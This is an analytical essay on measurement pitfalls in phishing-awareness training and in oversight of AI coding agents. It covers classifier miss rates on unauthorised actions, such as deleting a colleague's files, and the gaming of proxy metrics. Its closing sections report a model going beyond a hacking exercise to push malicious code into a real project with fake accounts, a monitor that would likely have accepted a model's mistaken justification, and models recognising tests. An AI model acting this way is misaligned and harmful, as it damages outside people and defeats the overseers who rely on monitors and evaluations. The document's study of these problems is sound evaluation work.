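Ji and colleagues designed their test around that judgement. They wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old jobs on a shared computing cluster or restarting a faulty service. Some requests named the exact target, others were as vague as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention", and the broadest covered a whole range of tickets. The agent worked in an isolated, simulated environment that contained both the user's jobs and other people's jobs with similar names. For each request, a fixed rule determined what the agent was allowed to act on, based on the ticket, the owner and whether the target was a test system or a live one.

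The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond what the rule allowed. The classifier let 115 of these through, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). This rate describes the protection a user would have had, so it counts unauthorised actions outside the classifier's scope as misses even though the classifier never checked them. Among the 91 unauthorised actions it did check, the classifier missed 64, or 70.3%, which is the better measure of how well it detects unauthorised actions.

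The classifier also blocked authorised actions. It blocked 22 of the 69 it examined (31.9%), compared with 29.7% of the unauthorised ones, so a block on these tasks was no evidence that the agent had overstepped.

The 70.3% miss rate is far outside the range consistent with Anthropic's 52 actions. Ji and colleagues nevertheless present the gap as "workload sensitivity, not a flaw in Anthropic's measurement". Anthropic's real actions came from everyday work in which an agent had accidentally gone too far. The benchmark deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side and left the request unclear, so it contains far more close calls than ordinary programming does. Click rates in the San Diego trial varied just as widely between lures, and those figures don't contradict each other.

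The mix of tasks affects the result even within the benchmark. The classifier missed 53% of unauthorised actions when the task was to cancel jobs and 93% when it was to clean up stored files. File clean-up accounted for 84 of the 142 unauthorised actions, and without it the overall miss rate would be 64%.

Ji and colleagues also ran the same requests with no permission checks. The agent completed 29.7% of tasks safely without the classifier and 32.8% with it, a difference of four tasks in 128 that could easily be chance. This comparison is closer to what a buyer needs than a miss rate, because it includes what the agent does after a block and how often blocks interfere with legitimate work. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of comparison in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, switching protections on and off in six coding agents over 2,500 trials. The effects varied by protection,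 product and task, and some settings that stopped attacks also stopped much useful work.

### Rules that the request left out

Calling an action unauthorised assumes that somebody has set a limit. Ji and colleagues regard their labels as objective because a fixed rule produced them. They had Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, apply the rule to each action, and a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44. This suggests that the model applied the rule fairly consistently, but it doesn't show that anyone could have worked out the rule from the request.

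To examine that question, Yang and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and on two competitors, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's classifier missed 54% of unauthorised actions, Codex's missed 93% and Qwen Code's missed 80%. The researchers found that 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke a limit that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the output of the agent's commands. For example, one user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets without specifying whose files. The benchmark allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the classifier approved deleting a colleague's.

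The researchers then added a statement of the limits to each request and had the classifiers judge the same recorded actions again. One statement allowed the agent to delete only files in the development environment that belonged to a user called Alex and to one component of the software.

| Product | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
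|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Misses and false alarms both fell, so the classifiers had not simply become more cautious. Most of the original misses therefore resulted from missing information. When the researchers reran the complete tasks with the limits stated, the agents attempted no unauthorised actions in 384 runs, so the classifiers had none to catch.

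The high miss rates still matter, even if they seem unfair, because people do ask for old files to be deleted without saying whose, and the colleague's files are lost whether or not the request mentioned them. The user who typed the request usually knows the unstated limit, so an attentive user at an approval prompt has an advantage over any classifier that sees only the text. The lower rates also come from ideal conditions, because Yang and colleagues took their added sentences from the benchmark's answer key, and real users would leave things out or get them wrong.

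Even when the user set a clear limit, the classifier didn't always block actions that breached it. In one of the Codex runs, it rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. Most of its explanations mentioned that the action was small or reversible. These approvals are misses if every breach of the user's limits counts as one, but might not be if only serious damage counts.

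### What a miss rate belongs to

A miss rate is specific to the cases tested, the definition of danger and the version of the product. Yang and colleagues ask researchers who publish miss rates to describe how they labelled the actions, what limits the requests contained and what information the classifier could see.

The mix of cases matters because an overall miss rate is a weighted average. Suppose that 90% of the dangerous actions at one company resemble Anthropic's real set, with a miss rate of 17%, and 10% resemble the ambiguous requests, with a miss rate of 70%. The company's overall miss rate would be 0.9 × 17% + 0.1 × 70%, or about 22%. If the two kinds were equally common, the same classifier would miss about 44%. To estimate its own miss rate from a published test, a company would need to know roughly what mix of dangerous actions its agents take.

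Repeating a test on the same version can also change the result, because the models behind these classifiers do not always produce the same output for the same input. Yang and colleagues had Claude Code judge the same 24 unauthorised actions three times, with the same requests. It missed 13, 10 and 16 of them (54%, 42% and 67%). A vendor that ran such a test several times and published the best run could report a large improvement without changing anything.

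Changing the model behind a classifier can reduce misses but raise false alarms. When the same researchers gave Claude Code's classifier a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, misses on those 24 actions fell from 10 to 1. However, the new model refused to answer in all 197 cases sent to the slower second pass, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False alarms on a separate set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134. As in the Carnegie Mellon website study, the catch rate improved partly or wholly because of indiscriminate suspicion. Stronger models for Codex and Qwen Code did not reduce misses.

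A benchmark may list a product by name but test a modified version of it. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which compares approval systems for coding agents, includes an entry for "Claude Code Auto Mode" that used Anthropic's software and instructions but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier model. That is a reasonable way to compare designs, but any miss rate measured this way would not describe the product as Anthropic sells it.

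Anthropic's March figures are for a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the company advised against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems. Anthropic evaluated a later version in August. Auto mode became the built-in starting mode on every plan with release 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The version that Yang and colleagues tested in November used Claude Sonnet 5. Many more people now rely on the classifier than in March, and most of them have never used the version that the 17% figure describes.

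## Before-and-after figures and other comparisons without random assignment

Organisations that buy phishing training rarely test it with a randomised trial. More often they compare click rates before and after the training. Published figures of this kind show much larger benefits than the trials do. The best-known figures come from KnowBe4, the company that supplied San Diego's annual course. Among its customers, the share of employees who fall for a test email drops from about one in three to about one in 24 within a year.

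### Three studies with falling click rates

In *Spotlight on Phishing*, Quinkert, Degeling and Holz of Ruhr University Bochum analysed 429,418 simulated phishing emails that a consulting company sent to employees of 77 clients between November 2018 and April 2020. Each employee got up to four emails in the first few weeks and up to 14 more over the rest of the year. Employees clicked on 19.1% of the early emails and 10.6% of the later ones.

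The study had no untrained group, since every employee received the tests and anyone who clicked learned at once that the email was a test. It also had no clean "before" period, because the clients told their staff about the training in advance. Only 14 of the 77 clients had finished the second phase. Eight large clients accounted for about half of the emails, so the overall figures mostly describe them. If each client counts equally, the average click rate fell from 15.7% to 10.4%, about five points instead of eight and a half. The records did not link emails to individuals, so it is unclear whether the people who clicked early on were the ones who improved.

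*Evaluating Organizational Phishing Awareness Training on an Enterprise Scale* (Hillman, Harel and Toch, 2023) describes three rounds of test emails sent to the staff of an Israeli financial institution. In July 2021, 25% of 4,650 employees clicked. That share fell to 13% in October and 7% in January 2022. The share who reported the email rose from 8% to 18%.

Everyone received the training between the July and October rounds, so there was no untrained group from October on. The researchers varied only the training's timing and wording. Three branches, with 76 staff in total, received the material 2, 7 or 14 days before the October test, and everyone else received it at least 60 days before. The timing made no significant difference, but at a click rate of 13%, a branch of about 25 people would produce only three or four clicks, so the comparison could hardly have detected an effect. Hillman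 and colleagues conclude that training made employees less vulnerable, but they observed only that clicks fell after it.

The newest of the three studies, *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025), tested compulsory training among more than 1,300 employees at 20 subsidiaries of a European holding company through 2024. Anyone who clicked a bad link, downloaded an attachment or submitted personal details had to complete a short course before going back to work. The share of test emails that led to an unsafe action fell from 8.5% in January, before the training began, to an average of 4.2% in the last three months of the year.

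The researchers randomly divided the staff into 30 groups, but only to balance the groups and make it harder for colleagues to warn each other. All 30 groups had the same training, so this study had no untrained group either. The company also held awareness sessions for all staff in June and October. The researchers saw no significant short-term change after these sessions, though they had few tests to judge by.

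Tóth and colleagues report that about 70% of the employees who failed one test never failed another, and they describe people who received the feedback as "70% less likely" to repeat the mistake. The second statement doesn't follow from the first. Each employee got about ten emails, and 5.1% of all emails led to an unsafe action. If everyone had a 5.1% chance of failing each test and nobody learned anything, about 78% of those who failed at least once would fail only once, because failures are rare. The reported figure is a little lower, probably because some employees are more susceptible than others.

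### The KnowBe4 benchmark

KnowBe4 publishes an annual benchmark whose main measure is the "Phish-prone Percentage". The company's *2022 Phishing by Industry Benchmarking Report* (2022) calculates this from the number of employees who clicked a link or opened an infected attachment during a testing campaign. According to its *Phishing by Industry Benchmarking Report* (2025), a new customer's staff get a simulated phishing email before any KnowBe4 training, another within 90 days of training, and another after a year or more.

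The latest figures, from KnowBe4's *2026 Phishing by Industry Benchmarking Report* (2026), are almost the same as the previous year's.

| Source | Before training | Within 90 days | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 report | 33.2% | 20.1% | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| 2025 report, main text | 33.1% | 19.8% | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| 2025 report, closing chart | 34.3% | 18.9% | 4.6% | Not given |

A press release from KnowBe4 (2026) reports a sample of 42 million simulations, 14.8 million users and 64,000 organisations. It describes the fall from 33.2% to 4.2% as a 79% reduction, but the company's summary of the report, dated the same day, gives the correct figure of 87%. The 79% is the fall from the 90-day figure of 20.1%. The closing chart in the 2025 report also covers 11.9 million users instead of the 14.5 million in the main text, so it may be left over from an earlier edition.

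KnowBe4's omissions matter more than these slips. Neither the 2025 report nor the company's summaries of the 2026 report include a control group. They don't give the number of organisations behind each percentage or describe the emails. They also don't say whether the same organisations were measured at the start and at one year, or whether the later emails were as hard to spot as the first. KnowBe4 (2026) nevertheless concludes on its page for the 2026 report that "training works".

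A very large sample measures both percentages precisely enough to establish that the second is lower, but it does not help explain why.

### How click rates can fall when nobody has learned anything

The later lures may have been easier to spot, as San Diego's widely varying click rates suggest. In July, each employee at the Israeli institution got one of three emails at random. An email about parking arrangements fooled 34.5% of recipients, and one with COVID-19 guidelines fooled 10.3%. That 24-point gap between two lures in the same round was larger than the 18-point fall from July to January.

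Part of this explanation can be checked. About two thirds of the July emails used the recipient's name and appealed to their interests, compared with just over a third of the January ones. These personalised emails got far more clicks in both rounds. If January's mix had matched July's, the January click rate would have been about 9.5% instead of 7%, so the change in the mix accounts for only about two of the 18 points. But an email about renewing a COVID-19 pass may be less tempting than one offering a choice of holiday gifts, and adjusting for the mix can't remove that difference.

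The rise in reporting is better evidence that the Israeli staff changed their behaviour. Easier lures probably didn't cause the rise, because in January the two emails that fooled the fewest people also drew the fewest reports. Weaker cues in the later emails also seem unlikely to explain the decline that Tóth and colleagues found, because every kind of emotional and contextual cue they tested became less effective at about the same rate over the year.

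Staff turnover can also change a click rate. At the holding company, new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce during hiring periods but accounted for about 25% of the failures, so they failed at least three times as often as their colleagues. A company that first tests its staff just after a hiring round will start with a high click rate, which will fall as the newcomers learn what their employer's genuine emails look like. At the holding company, turnover probably made the improvement smaller, since most new staff joined in May and around the end of summer, after the January baseline.

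In a vendor's figures, the more serious problem is customers who leave. Suppose 100 organisations of equal size sign up for training. In 40 of them 10% of staff click, and in the other 60 45% do, so the average click rate is 31%. The training has no effect on anyone. Over the year, 45 of the 60 weaker organisations cancel, perhaps because organisations that neglect security also neglect training. The 55 that remain have an average click rate of 19.5%. The vendor can truthfully report that the average fell by more than a third, although the click rate did not fall in any organisation.

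KnowBe4's groups do seem to change. Its 42 million simulations work out at about 2.8 per user. If each simulation is one email to one user, that is too few to test everybody at all four points in the table, so the percentages must come from partly different people. Drop-out alone is unlikely to explain the fall from 33.2% to 4.2%, because the only organisations left would have to be ones that started at around 4%. But KnowBe4 could remove most of the doubt by publishing the starting figure for the organisations that reached one year.

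Click rates may also fall because staff learn to recognise the tests. After several months they may know the supplier's style, the web addresses it uses or when in the month a test usually arrives. Somebody who ignores an email because it looks like an IT department test counts as a success, but may be no better at spotting a criminal's email. Quinkert and colleagues acknowledge that their data contain no real phishing emails and so can't show any effect on employees' ability to recognise them. Tóth and colleagues also accept that knowing about the exercises may have made their participants more cautious. That caution could be useful if it extended to real attacks, but we can't tell whether it does from a falling click rate on tests.

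Finally, the starting month may have been unusually bad. Click rates vary with the lure, the season and how busy people are. If the rate is normally between 6% and 14%, and management orders training after a month at 14%, the next month will probably be better even if the training does nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The holding company's baseline was a single month. With about 1,300 employees, chance would shift that month's rate by only a point or two, but the choice of lures could shift it much more, because the success rates of the 31 templates ranged from 0% to 36%. The lowest month, August at 2.8%, is no more reliable as an end point, because almost the whole company was away for one week of it and many emails went unread.

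A randomised control group deals with all of these except test recognition. If the training that Ho and colleagues tested had produced KnowBe4's 87% reduction, the trained groups at San Diego would have clicked on about 1.8% of emails instead of 12.0%. The comparison is a little unfair to KnowBe4, because its figures start before customers have had any of its training, while San Diego's staff already took the annual course. But we can't tell from KnowBe4's benchmark how much difference that makes.

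A company can easily make the same mistake with an oversight tool for its AI agents if it counts harmful actions in the month before it turns on a classifier and again in the month after. It may have bought the tool because an agent had just deleted something important, which would make the first month unusually bad. The developer may have released a better model in between. Users who find the classifier annoying may switch it off, which removes their sessions from the second count. Comparing people who use a tool with people who don't, as Anthropic did with flagged sessions, avoids the problem of changes over time, but the two groups may differ from the start.

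### Why past clickers click again

Hydari and colleagues tried to solve these problems with statistics, using their university records from June 2016 to February 2020. Employees who had clicked on one test clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who had not. A naive reading is that clicking and then seeing the training page made people 10.8 percentage points more likely to click on the next test.

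But the same pattern would appear even if nothing had affected anyone. For example, an organization might have 200 careless employees who click on 30% of tests and 800 careful ones who click on 5%, with neither rate changing over time. On the first test, 60 careless and 40 careful employees click. On the second test, 18 of those 60 and 2 of those 40 click again, or 20% of the 100. Of the 900 who didn't click on the first test, 42 careless and 38 careful employees click on the second, or 8.9%. These rates are very close to the university's.

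Comparing each employee with their own average cancels out lasting differences between people, but with only about ten tests per person, it makes clicking on one test appear to reduce clicking on the others even when it has no effect. Someone who clicks on two of ten tests at random has one click among the other nine (11%) if we set aside a test they clicked on, but two (22%) if we set aside one they didn't. Hydari and colleagues ran this kind of analysis and found an 8.8-point fall after a click, which they reject as an artefact. A vendor with the same data could have published this fall as proof that the training page works.

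They used two other adjustments instead. The person-level adjustment estimates each employee's general susceptibility from whether they clicked on their first test, how many tests they received, what those campaigns were like on average, and their department and job status. It also allows for a lasting personal tendency that these facts don't capture. The model then estimates how much a recent click adds for people with similar underlying susceptibility.

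The weighting adjusts for each employee's record up to that point, including earlier clicks and reports and the time since the last test. An employee with a bad record is more likely to click on both the current test and the next one. Earlier training pages helped to shape that record, so holding it constant in an ordinary model could hide part of the training's effect, as could the adjustment for earlier clicks in the San Diego model.

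Weighting counts some people more than others. Suppose 100 employees have a bad record and 30 of them click, while 100 have a good record and 5 of them click, so 30 of the 35 clickers have a bad record. Weighting counts each clicker with a bad record 3.3 times (1 divided by 0.30) and each clicker with a good record 20 times (1 divided by 0.05), so that each group of clickers counts as 100 people. The same method makes the non-clickers count as 100 people with each kind of record. Clickers and non-clickers then have equally good records on average, so their records can't explain any remaining difference in what they do next. Hydari and colleagues used a gentler version of these weights and capped the most extreme ones so that a few unusual people could not dominate the result.

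| Analysis | What it accounts for | Change in the chance of clicking on the next test |
|---|---|---|
| Raw comparison | Nothing | +10.8 points |
| Simple model | Which campaign came next | +11.6 points |
| Weighting | Also each person's record so far | +9.8 points |
| Person-level adjustment | Also lasting differences between people | +1.4 points |
| Both adjustments | Record and lasting differences | +7.1 points |

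Making both adjustments gives a larger estimate, 7.1 points, than the person-level adjustment alone, probably because some of the difference between careless and careful people remains in it. The standard software for the person-level model can't use the weights, so the combined version has to leave out the extra personal tendency and rely only on the recorded facts. Hydari and colleagues therefore treat 7.1 as a plausible upper limit and 1.4 as a lower one.

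The range is wide enough to change the conclusion. The paper states that 85% to 90% of repeat clicking reflects who employees are. That holds if the true effect is 1.4 points. If it is 7.1 points, which the paper presents as its main estimate, lasting differences and past records together explain only about 39% of the simple model's 11.6 points. The true effect could also be below the lower limit, because that limit ignores changes in people's records, and accounting for those changes by weighting reduced the simple estimate by almost two points.

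Both methods also depend on assumptions that nobody can fully check. Weighting assumes that the university recorded everything that changes over time and affects both one click and the next. If it did not record workload, for example, an employee with a heavy workload for two months might click on two tests in a row because of it, and the estimate would wrongly include the second click as an effect of the first. Weighting also requires that employees, whatever their records, had some chance of clicking and some chance of not clicking. The person-level adjustment assumes that a few recorded facts are a good enough guide to susceptibility, although the university had no record of whether some employees, a third of the total, were faculty or staff.

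The effect also depended on how similar the next lure was. After a click, the estimated increase was 4.1 points if the next email shared none of the first email's persuasion cues, such as urgency or an appeal to curiosity, and 11.1 points if it used exactly the same cues. Hydari and colleagues suggest that similar cues trigger the same habits. An organisation that followed each test with a very different one would therefore probably see less repeat clicking, even if its training pages had taught nothing.

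These estimates do not show that the training page does harm. Every employee who clicked saw a page, so the study can only compare employees who clicked and saw a page with employees who didn't click. If clicking without bad consequences encouraged more later clicks than the page prevented, the estimate would be positive even though the page helped. The San Diego trial included employees who clicked and saw no page, so the small benefit it found from similar training doesn't contradict the university's data.

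An analyst of AI oversight records would have the same difficulty if a tool intervened only in sessions that already looked risky. Those sessions would contain more harm than the rest, even if every intervention had helped. To estimate the benefit, the analyst would need to compare them with equally risky sessions in which the tool did not intervene.

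## Measures that stand in for harm, and how they are gamed

A good comparison can show whether an intervention changed what an organisation counted, but the count may have little to do with harm. A click rate is an easily counted stand-in for the breaches and losses the organisation cares about. The people who run a phishing programme choose the test emails and decide what counts as a click, so they can lower the click rate, sometimes unintentionally, without making anyone safer.

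### Choosing the lure

At San Diego, 30.80% of the people who received the vacation-policy email clicked on it, compared with 1.85% for the email about a login account. A security manager who sent the vacation email at the start of the year and the login email at the end could report a 94% reduction in clicks, more than KnowBe4's 87%. Those averages include the trained groups. In the control group, which never saw a training page, the click rates were 31.0% and 3.4%, a reduction of 89%.

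Sticking to one theme wouldn't prevent this. San Diego also sent an email about open enrolment, the period when American employees choose their benefits for the year. Like the vacation email, it concerned staff benefits, but only 7.6% of recipients clicked. Replacing the vacation email with this one cuts the click rate by three quarters. A manager who wanted a bigger training budget could send them in the opposite order to make the click rate rise.

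The click rate also depends on who is on the recipient list. Ho and colleagues removed anyone who never logged in during the study, because people who don't open their email can't click on it. If a company has 10,000 active staff with a click rate of 10%, adding 2,500 dormant accounts to the list lowers the rate to 8%, a slightly larger drop than the San Diego training produced.

Software can also click on links. In two of the early months at San Diego, a wrong setting let Microsoft's scanner follow the links in some test emails, and the researchers had to discard every click that came from Microsoft's network. Rozema and Davis warn that antivirus programs and browser extensions can do the same. A company that corrected such a setting halfway through the year would see its click rate fall even if its staff behaved no differently.

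Some organisations count repeat clickers instead, but that count depends on how many tests they send. Over eight tests at San Diego, 25.9% of staff clicked at least twice and 9.8% at least three times. With four tests a year, both figures would have been lower.

### The NIST Phish Scale

Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found the same variation in their own work, and NIST slides show click rates from 3.2% to 49.3%. They developed the Phish Scale to rate how hard a phishing email is for people to detect. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) explains how to apply it.

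The rater first counts the email's cues, the features that might reveal that it is phishing. The guide lists 23 kinds, including spelling mistakes, a generic greeting, and link text that hides the real address. Every instance counts, so five spelling mistakes are five cues. A count of one to eight is rated "few", nine to 14 "some", and 15 or more "many".

The rater then judges how well the story fits the recipients' work, which the guide calls premise alignment. Five elements each get a score of 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8:

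1. how closely the email imitates a workplace process
2. how relevant it is to the recipients' jobs
3. how well it fits current events
4. how worried people would be about ignoring it
5. how much training or warning they have had about such emails

The rater adds the first four scores and subtracts the fifth. A total of 10 or less is a weak fit, 11 to 17 is medium, and 18 or more is strong. The rater then combines the two parts to get the difficulty.

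| | Weak fit | Medium fit | Strong fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few cues | Moderately difficult | Very difficult | Very difficult |
| Some cues | Moderately to least difficult | Moderately difficult | Very difficult |
| Many cues | Least difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult |

Suppose a vacation-policy email has ten cues, and a rater scores the five elements 6, 6, 4, 4 and 2. The fifth score is subtracted from the sum of the others, so the total is 18. That counts as a strong fit, which makes the email very difficult to detect. A colleague who scored any one of the first four elements one step lower would get 16 and rate the email moderately difficult. Dawkins and Jacobs ask for a rater who knows the recipients' work and applies the scale consistently. That helps within one organisation, but it makes ratings from different organisations hard to compare. A manager with a target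 to meet also has a reason to rate later emails as harder than they are.

The ratings predict clicks on average. In the trial by Rozema and Davis, security staff rated 19 emails on the scale before the company sent them. Employees clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones. Switching from hard to easy lures would cut the click rate by 53%. Publishing the ratings would at least reveal the switch. Rozema and Davis point out that a company with a target click rate of about 2% could meet it by choosing easy lures.

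However, the ratings can correct for only part of the difference between lures. In that trial, hard emails drew about twice as many clicks as easy ones, but San Diego's most successful lure drew 17 times as many as its least successful. Ho and colleagues did not rate their lures, so it is unclear how much of that gap the scale would have explained.

The scale also has problems of its own. Imitating a business process counts as a cue, which makes the email easier to detect, but it also raises the score for fit, which makes it harder. Training lowers the rated difficulty through the fifth element, so a company that compares emails of equal rated difficulty before and after training will tend to use more tempting emails afterwards, which may hide a real benefit. Rozema and Davis question whether the scale will stay useful as criminals use AI to write emails without the usual mistakes. Most such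 emails would have few cues, so only the judgement about fit would separate them.

In *Phish Out of Water*, a newer NIST study, Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tested 26 cues on more than 50,000 Walmart employees, of whom 7.22% clicked and 16.81% reported the email. Preliminary results from a follow-up survey suggest that the type of cue made no difference to clicking. That would be a reason to count all types equally, as the scale does, but it doesn't show that emails with more cues are easier to detect.

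A company can avoid most of these judgements by reusing its lures. It could send the vacation email to a random half of its staff in January and to the other half in December, so that both tests use the same lure but nobody sees it twice.

### Staff who recognise the test

Reusing a lure doesn't help if staff have learned to recognise tests. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, and a convincing phishing email would fool 100 of them. Over a year, 400 employees learn what the supplier's tests look like and stop clicking on them. If those 400 were as careful as the rest, the click rate on tests falls from 10% to 6%, but a convincing email from a criminal would still fool 100 people.

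Colleagues can warn each other about test emails. San Diego sent its test emails on roughly one day a month, using one to four different emails each time, so one message in a group chat could have warned a large part of a department. Such warnings are valuable if people also send them about real attacks. The click rate doesn't show whether a colleague wrote "this is phishing" or "this is the IT test".

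Staff can also set up their email to detect the tests automatically. The organisation has to configure its filters to let test emails through, and San Diego's filter rules identified the tests by their web domains and content. An employee who notices the same domains, or an identifying line in the email's hidden header, can write a mail rule that moves every test into a folder. That employee will have a perfect record but no extra protection, because criminals use other domains.

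Penalties probably encourage this behaviour. San Diego assured its staff that their results would not affect their employment. Staff had more reason to look out for tests in the trial where a second failure meant compulsory training and a message to their manager. An organisation could measure the problem by sending a random half of its staff a test from an unfamiliar domain without the usual header. If that half clicked much more often, staff had probably been recognising the usual tests.

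### Counting reports as well as clicks

A click does not always lead to a compromise. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, staff clicked on 12.5% of test emails, but in the campaigns that asked for a password, they gave one in only 3.0% of cases. Some people also click, realise their mistake and report the email to the security team, but they still count only as failures in the click rate.

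One early report can protect everyone else, because the security team can block the link and delete the email from other inboxes before most people have read it. Rozema and Davis measured whether the first report arrived before the first click, and it did for nine of the 17 emails that were both reported and clicked. The typical lead in those cases was about half an hour, so they suggest that the response would have to be automatic. They could not tell whether training affected the lead, because there were too few emails in each group.

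An organisation may not need many people to report phishing. The university's staff reported 5.6% of test emails. Those who had reported one test reported the next 43% of the time, compared with 4% for everyone else, so roughly two in five reports came from the small group who had also reported the previous test. Raising the average report rate may matter less than making sure that someone in this group receives each attack and that the security team acts quickly.

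Report rates are no harder to manipulate than click rates. A company that rewards reporting may get more reports of everything, and reports of genuine emails slow the security team down. Replacing calls to the help desk with a "Report Phish" button raises the recorded rate even if no more people report than before. Employees who recognize a test improve both measures, because they know not to click and can report it with no risk of being wrong. Counting reports of genuine emails would expose indiscriminate reporting, but only reports of real attacks can show whether staff spot phishing that isn't a test.

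### From clicks to breaches

Even a real fall in the click rate may not prevent many breaches. If recipients act independently, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the click rate and n is the number of recipients. The table applies this formula to a fall from 10% to 8.3%, about the size of the San Diego effect.

| Attack | Click rate 10% | Click rate 8.3% |
|---|---|---|
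| One recipient, chance of a click | 10% | 8.3% |
| Ten recipients, chance of at least one click | 65% | 58% |
| 100 recipients, chance of at least one click | 99.997% | 99.98% |
| 100 recipients, chance of a breach if one click in 100 causes one | 9.5% | 8.0% |

With 100 recipients, at least one click is almost certain either way. The click rate would have to fall to about 0.7% for the attacker to have an even chance of getting none. The last row of the table shows a case that critics of phishing training often leave out. If other defences stop 99 clicks in 100 from doing damage, each click adds a small chance of a breach, so the risk falls nearly in proportion to the number of clicks. The case for reducing clicks is therefore stronger in an organisation with good technical defences, although it also has less risk left to remove.

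Treating clicks as independent is a simplification. A run of clicks is less likely when colleagues warn each other and more likely when a whole department has a busy day.

Ho and colleagues cite a 2023 IBM finding that phishing was the largest single source of successful breaches, at 16%. If phishing breaches fell by the same 12% as clicks did at San Diego, breaches from all causes would fall by only about 2%.

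Records of actual incidents would be better evidence than this arithmetic. According to Ho and colleagues, Kweon and others studied 7,089 Korean organisations and found that those that spent more time on security training had fewer security incidents. Incidents are much closer to losses than clicks are, but the finding is only a correlation. An organisation that invests in training probably also updates its software and employs more security staff, and either could explain the difference. If organisations increased their training after an incident, though, the correlation could make training look less effective than it is. The study also compared hours of training, so it can't show whether lower click rates lead to fewer incidents.

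Insurance claims would measure the harm in money. An insurer could check whether policyholders with low click rates claim less, but it would face the same problem that well-run organisations may do better on both counts, whatever the effect of training. Claims data would also omit losses too small to claim for. None of the five workplace trials counted breaches or claims, and a trial that did would have to be very large. If 2% of untrained organisations suffered a phishing breach each year and training prevented 12% of these breaches, a trial would need roughly 50,000 organisations in each group to have a good chance of detecting the effect within a year.

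The size of losses varies widely as well. Rozema and Davis describe a series of attacks in 2022 and 2023, attributed to a group called Scattered Spider, that compromised 9,931 accounts at more than 130 organisations. One victim, the casino company MGM Resorts, estimated its losses at about $100 million. The average loss across a few hundred organisations would depend heavily on whether the sample included a loss that large.

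### Stand-in measures for AI oversight

For companies that oversee AI agents, the simplest thing to count is the approval rate, the share of prompts that users accept. A developer can lower this rate by asking about fewer harmless actions, which might look like evidence of more careful review. Suppose users see 1,000 approval prompts, 50 of them for dangerous actions, and refuse 30 of the dangerous ones and nothing else. The approval rate is 97%. If the developer stops asking about 800 harmless actions, users see 200 prompts and refuse the same 30, so the approval rate drops to 85%. Twenty dangerous actions get through in both cases. Having fewer prompts might make people read each one more carefully, but the approval rate would have dropped even if it didn't.

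Counts of blocks and alerts are even easier to misread. In the earlier example of 1,000 sessions, the classifier blocked 512 actions, only 12 of them dangerous. If its false-alarm rate doubled, it would block 1,012 actions, still only 12 of them dangerous. An agent that tries five versions of a forbidden command also produces five blocks for one averted harm. A company can also lower the count by making the monitor less sensitive, then claim that its agents behave better.

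The share of activity monitored depends on what the company includes in the total. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts (records of what the model did) in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and identified three incidents. At that point it could have reported scanning every relevant transcript, even though its search had missed some that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, and found no other incidents as serious.

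A monitor that covers every session can also misjudge what it reads. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) relays Anthropic's assessment that its monitor would probably not have flagged what Claude Mythos 5 did in one of the company's own incidents. The session would have counted as monitored, but the model had wrongly reasoned that its actions were acceptable, and the monitor would probably have accepted that explanation.

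Catch rates on easy cases are the closest equivalent to the login lure. Anthropic reported separate miss rates for Claude Code's classifier on 52 real dangerous actions (17%) and 1,000 artificial ones (5.7%). Pooling them would have given a miss rate of 6.3%, and adding more easy cases would have lowered it further. Rating the difficulty of dangerous actions, perhaps by how clearly the user had forbidden them, would make such pooling easier to spot, but the ratings would depend on a rater's judgement, as they do with the Phish Scale.

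### Models that recognise the test

An AI model can recognise a test much as an employee can. The best evidence from 2026 comes from an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July it was giving models hacking exercises that required them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that it allowed open internet access and disabled some safety filters to see what the models could do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

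Järviniemi and colleagues at UK AISI then built 100 simulated exercises to see how common this behaviour was. They counted how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise, and checked the models' written reasoning for signs that they suspected a test.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | What complicates the result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Suspected a test of its behaviour in only 2% of runs |
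| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | When it held back, mostly cited practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Stated that its tool results were fabricated in 24% of runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Suspected a test far more often than Mythos 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Suspected a test far more often than Mythos 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Suspected a test far more often than Mythos 5 |
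| GPT-5.5 | 0% | When it held back, mostly cited practical obstacles |

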